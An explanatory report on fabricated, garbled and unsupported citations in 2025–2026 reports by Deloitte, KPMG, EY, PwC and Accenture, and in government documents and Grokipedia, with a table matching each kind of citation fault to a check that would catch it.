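| Report | What investigators found | What the publisher did |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Canada on health staffing, May 2025 | Nonexistent papers under real researchers' names | Corrected some citations and stood by the recommendations |
| Deloitte Australia on welfare compliance, July 2025 | Nonexistent papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment | Apologised, repaid part of the fee and corrected the report |
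| KPMG on agentic AI, October 2025 | 40 of 45 references inaccurate or too vague to identify | Withdrew the report in June 2026 |
| EY Canada on loyalty-scheme fraud, late 2025 | 16 of 27 sources nonexistent | Withdrew the report and began a review |
| PwC Middle East, four reports, 2024–2026 | Four fake references, and real ones that don't support the claims | Began updating "a limited number" of citations |
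| Accenture and IE University on agriculture, 2025 | 15 of 89 references flagged | Blamed human error and promised a corrected version |

### Invented works

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that enforces the conditions attached to welfare payments. Deloitte's task included comparing the system's code with legislation and policy, according to a document from the Australian Department of Finance.

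Chris Rudge, a researcher of health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the 237-page report was "full of fabricated references" and alerted the media, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. After a journalist contacted the department, a deputy secretary asked Deloitte to respond by the end of the day, according to an email published by DEWR. Deloitte had cited papers that don't exist and attributed a quotation to a federal court judgment that doesn't contain it. The false quotation is a serious fault in a review meant to compare a system with the law, and a program could have found it by searching the judgment for the quoted words.

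Deloitte's corrected report, published in October 2025, dropped more than a dozen references and footnotes. According to an Australian newspaper story, *Deloitte AI report* (2025), the corrected version also disclosed for the first time that its authors had used a tool based on GPT-4o to address what they called "traceability and documentation gaps". The tool ran on the department's own cloud account. Accounting Times noted that Deloitte hadn't confirmed what caused the mistakes.

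DEWR's notice, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". A later notice on the same page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2026), records that another corrected version replaced the report on 3 February 2026.

Deloitte's Canadian firm had already delivered a 526-page report on health staffing to the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The *Independent*, a local news outlet, found that the report cited made-up papers to support cost-effectiveness analyses. Some of these papers listed real researchers as authors. One named Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, alongside six other people, only three of whom she had ever worked with. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) quotes Deloitte Canada's reply that AI "was not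 used to write the report" but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". If so, Deloitte may have written some claims first and looked for sources later, which is riskier than starting from the sources.

EY Canada's report on fraud in loyalty schemes lists a McKinsey "Loyalty Economics Report (2022)" in its table of resources, but McKinsey never wrote such a report. *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero's series on the large consulting firms, traced the title to a post that a British financial technology magazine had published six months earlier. EY's writers, or the tool they used, had copied the reference along with the claim that $200 billion in points sits unused each year. Elsewhere, EY's report gives $200 billion as the value of all loyalty points, used and unused.

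A pipeline could repeat this mistake without inventing anything. If its database contained the blog post, a checker would find both the claim and the McKinsey title in a real source record. The checker would have to search for the McKinsey report to discover the problem.

GPTZero's evidence for some of the other EY references is weaker. For one article on hacked airline accounts, GPTZero says that the link is dead and that the page "has been removed or never existed". A web archive can sometimes distinguish between these two faults, as Rao and colleagues did when they tested dead addresses. According to Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services*, GPTZero classed 16 of the 27 references as nonexistent and said that another four "may not exist online".

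### Real works with false details

Most of the bad references in KPMG's report loosely match real sources. The report, *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, describes companies that supposedly use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero judged five of its 45 references accurate, found probable sources for 28 that had wrong details, and couldn't identify the remaining 12. One reference is titled "Zelora: Home Electrification Made Accessible with Smart Technology". The nearest match is a press release with a different date, titled "Intellihub and Bunnings Launch Zelora: A Game-Changer for Home Electrification in Australia".

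A lookup that accepts near matches would pass this reference, while one that requires an exact title would report that the work doesn't exist. So the program has to retrieve the best match and compare the title, authors, date and publisher one by one. This check also fails for the 12 unidentifiable references. One of them reads, in full, "Alza.cz. AI-enhanced Retail Logistics. 2025", but Alza is a large online shop with many web pages, and the reference doesn't show which one is meant. Logging each source's address would prevent this problem.

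A count of bad references is hard to interpret when it can include real works cited with false details. GPTZero flagged 31 references in three papers linked to Accenture: 15 of 89 in the agriculture report, seven of 102 in *ContextEcho* and nine of 54 in *Authenticity Debt*. The last two were papers by Accenture researchers, not official company publications. GPTZero flags real works with wrong authors or titles as well as invented ones, so Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) warns against treating the 31 as proven nonexistent studies, despite its headline.

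Wrong details don't prove that a language model wrote the reference either. Toby Murray, who had seen flagged references while helping to select papers for a security conference, pointed out that ordinary citation tools such as Google Scholar make errors too. GPTZero excludes spelling mistakes and dead links from its definition for this reason, but it has to guess which other errors are human. The company acknowledges that its software has a higher rate of false alarms than of misses, because the software flags anything it can't verify online. The company says its staff checked the references in these reports by hand.

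### Real works that don't support the claim

GPTZero matched 33 of KPMG's references to a source and also judged whether each source supported KPMG's claim. The following counts combine the two sets of verdicts.

| Verdict on the reference | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong details, less serious (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
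| Wrong details, classed as hallucinated (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but references with accurate bibliographic details were no more likely to support the text than those with errors. A checker that compared only these details would have passed two references whose sources don't support the claims and rejected 11 whose sources do, although those 11 still needed correcting.

KPMG cited a Microsoft customer story as evidence that the Dutch telecoms company KPN uses AI agents, but the agents in the story are human customer service workers. It also cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway uses AI agents to recommend trips, but the release doesn't mention AI. Another footnote seems to belong two paragraphs earlier. A checker would mark the footnoted claim as unsupported, even though the source may support a different sentence.

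Some of GPTZero's labels are less convincing than others. It gave one source only "partial support" because it considered the website poor, but the quality of a website doesn't determine whether its text supports the claim. GPTZero also doesn't say that more than one person assigned the labels, and trained annotators often disagree about whether a source supports a claim.

In four reports from PwC Middle East, unsupported claims were a bigger problem than invented works. GPTZero found only four references that met its definition of a fake, but many real sources that had little to do with the text citing them. One report cited the International Energy Agency for 13 million public charging points in China, but the agency's figure for 2024 was 3.58 million. Another cited a page about product packaging laws as evidence about batteries. Both links would have passed a test that only checked whether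 they worked.

Accenture's report has a similar fault. It claims that AI raised the accuracy of detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador to 99.1%. According to GPTZero, the cited study is about cocoa growing in Africa. The *Financial Times* separately reported that some claims in Accenture's report aren't supported by the sources it cites. A checker can catch the cocoa error only if it compares the place as well as the figure, and models often miss such details.

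### Invented case studies

*Transforming Governance*, one of the four PwC reports, promotes Citizen Pulse, a system for gathering public feedback with AI, and claims that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia use it. The footnotes lead mainly to government home pages, and GPTZero found no mention of Citizen Pulse on any of the cited pages.

It did find that PwC had run surveys under the same name in Australia between 2018 and 2023. The case study may therefore be a distorted account of an older product, and the lack of public evidence doesn't rule out an unannounced contract. Even so, the sources PwC provides give a reader no reason to believe the claim.

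The evidence against KPMG is stronger because its supposed customers disputed its accounts of their AI use. They included the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*. For example, KPMG had written that the health service in Greater Manchester used AI agents to sort patients by urgency and predict readmissions. The footnote cited an announcement about software that helps diagnose lung cancer, according to Futurism's *Insulting Firm*. KPMG may have started from a real project and added the claim about agents.

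KPMG also wrote that Emirates passengers can change their flights through a chatbot called Sara. Sara is a robot assistant and can't change bookings. KPMG's claim had no footnote, so checking only cited sentences would have missed it.

The cases suggest matching each fault to a different check.

| Fault | Example | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented work | The paper credited to Tomblin Murphy | Look up the reference in a catalogue or the journal's own index |
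| Invented quotation | The court judgment in Deloitte's Australian report | Search the original for the exact words |
| Real work with false details | KPMG's altered press release titles | Compare each detail with the original |
| Real work that doesn't say what the authors claim | The African cocoa study | Entailment check against the full source |
| Invented case study with a citation | Citizen Pulse in Denmark | Entailment check |
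| Invented case study without a citation | Sara, the Emirates chatbot | Flag the missing citation, then search or ask the organisation |

A lookup takes the least effort of these checks and would have exposed the faults that embarrassed Deloitte, but it would have helped little with PwC's. An entailment check can catch more, but it needs the text of the source, which a reference to a home page or an unidentifiable article doesn't provide. A pipeline should treat such a reference as a failure rather than skip it.

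### Government documents and Grokipedia

Governments have also published false references. In May 2025 the news site NOTUS found that seven works cited in the US government's *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health didn't exist. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues". Formatting could explain a garbled date, but not a citation to a nonexistent study. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI errors caused trouble for governments, including South Africa's.

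Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, differs from all of these because its publisher openly uses a language model to write the articles. In *What Did Elon Change?* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis compared nearly all of Grokipedia with the English Wikipedia. Much of Grokipedia's text derived from Wikipedia, but its articles were much longer and their sources were very different. Grokipedia cited many more websites that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted, with dozens of citations to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars.

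The checks in the table would not necessarily catch a citation to Infowars, because the page exists, its details can be correct, and it may well support the sentence that cites it. Screening for source quality needs a separate list or judgment, such as STORM's source filter. The comparison favors Wikipedia because it judges Grokipedia partly by Wikipedia's own rules, but ratings by outside researchers pointed the same way. The comparison also covers an early version of Grokipedia, and it measures which sources the site cites, not how often they support the text.

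### What the cases are evidence of

The errors in the consulting firms' reports may have gone unnoticed because nobody reviewed the reports. In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" on the Australian report, and GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the sources at all. Academic papers are better evidence that reviewers can miss false references. In *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, Goldman (2026) reports that GPTZero found more than 100 invented citations in papers that reviewers at NeurIPS had accepted. Reviewers normally judge a paper's argument and may never look up its references.

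These cases can't show how common the faults are. GPTZero runs a program that searches for public reports by large consulting firms and scans them, but in its investigations of EY, KPMG and PwC it doesn't say how many reports passed. It also chose three claims to discuss from each of three PwC reports, and all nine were unsupported. That proves the reports contain serious errors, but it doesn't give an error rate because the claims were hand-picked.

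GPTZero gains customers when such stories spread, which is a reason to look for confirmation. Several cases have it. The *Financial Times* verified the KPMG errors with the organisations concerned, and EY and KPMG withdrew their reports. The Australian case began with an academic and the Newfoundland case with a local news outlet, not with GPTZero.

Surveys of research papers give a better estimate of how common false references are because they start from a defined collection. *Raconteur* cites a study in *The Lancet* that found fabricated references in 56.9 of every 10,000 recent biomedical papers, 12 times as many as in 2023. Another study estimated that 2% of citations on the Social Science Research Network, an archive of papers, were hallucinated. These figures can't be compared directly, since the first is a share of papers and the second a share of citations, and neither applies to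 consulting reports.

The cause of the errors is often uncertain too. GPTZero's detector gave an 84% chance that *Transforming Governance* was entirely AI-generated, but that figure is another model's output and doesn't show who or what chose the references. A web address in a different PwC report is stronger evidence, because it ends with a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links. The tag shows that someone used ChatGPT to find that source, but not that ChatGPT wrote the text. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) still lists the system behind KPMG's report and the extent of AI's involvement as unconfirmed. Accenture told the *Financial Times* that its review found "no evidence" of AI hallucinations but wouldn't explain how it reached that conclusion.

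### Money, policy and onward citation

Newfoundland and Labrador paid almost $1.6 million for its report, and the Australian one cost about $290,000. Much of the work may have been sound, so these sums don't measure the cost of the errors. Deloitte maintained in both countries that the corrections left its findings intact, and DEWR agreed that the substance of the Australian review stood. Correcting a footnote to a well-known fact may leave a finding intact, but that is harder to accept for the Canadian cost-effectiveness analyses, which drew conclusions from papers that don't exist. A government choosing between ways to recruit nurses needs to know whether each option worked elsewhere, and an invented study gives it false evidence.

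The errors also spread. A *Canberra Times* article that mentioned EY's report ran in more than 60 Australian newspapers. Trade publications and a large Czech newspaper repeated material from KPMG's report. When GPTZero asked chatbots about the subjects of these reports, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all drew on EY's, and ChatGPT and Gemini cited KPMG's. GPTZero chose the questions, so its examples show that chatbots can use these reports as sources, but not how often they do.

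A report-writing pipeline that retrieves such a document can't easily detect its errors. If it cites KPMG's report for a sentence about AI agents at Swiss Federal Railways, the sentence is grounded but false, like the one based on the hospital clerk's typing error. To find KPMG's error, the pipeline has to open the source KPMG cited, which describes train travel and doesn't mention agents. It should therefore trace any important claim in a secondary report back to the original, as an investigator did with the McKinsey title.

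The problem is worse now that reports are cheap to generate. AstraZeneca's pipeline drafts a technical report for a few dollars, whereas GPTZero needed what it calls "extensive detective work" to match the vague references in a single document. Writers save time by leaving out web addresses and exact titles, but every careful reader then has to track down the sources. Readers used to take a consulting firm's name as a sign that someone had already done this work.

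### How institutions have responded

Deloitte agreed to repay only the last instalment under its Australian contract, and nobody had announced a refund for the Canadian report when Paoli wrote about it in November 2025. More firms have withdrawn reports than explained the errors. Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* reports that EY was reviewing why it had published the study. A KPMG spokesperson, quoted in Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI*, said the firm expects staff to "validate content and verify independent sources". PwC Middle East said it takes accuracy seriously, according to The Decoder's *PwC has allegedly published AI-generated reports containing false or fabricated sources*. IE University, Accenture's partner, promised corrections and stronger safeguards.

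Removing a report doesn't correct the newspaper articles and chatbot answers that have already repeated its claims. A correction notice that lists each false claim would be more useful for correcting them than a missing page, and it would let other authors check whether they had relied on any of those claims.

Disclosure of AI use has mostly come after publication. Deloitte named GPT-4o only in the corrected Australian report, and readers can't tell from its phrase "traceability and documentation gaps" which references the tool produced. A rule that only requires authors to state that they used AI would have the same weakness. Clients could instead ask for the log of the run and a stored copy of every cited source, and check a sample before paying.

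Academic venues have begun to screen submissions. GPTZero says that the conferences ICLR, IJCAI and ICSE use its citation checker, which should catch many invented works but does not check whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it. On 31 October 2025, the computer science section of the preprint archive arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Moderators had been receiving hundreds of reviews a month and described most as little more than annotated bibliographies. The rule reduces the number of low-effort surveys that moderators have to read, but it offers less assurance about the references in the remaining surveys, since peer reviewers at NeurIPS let false references through.
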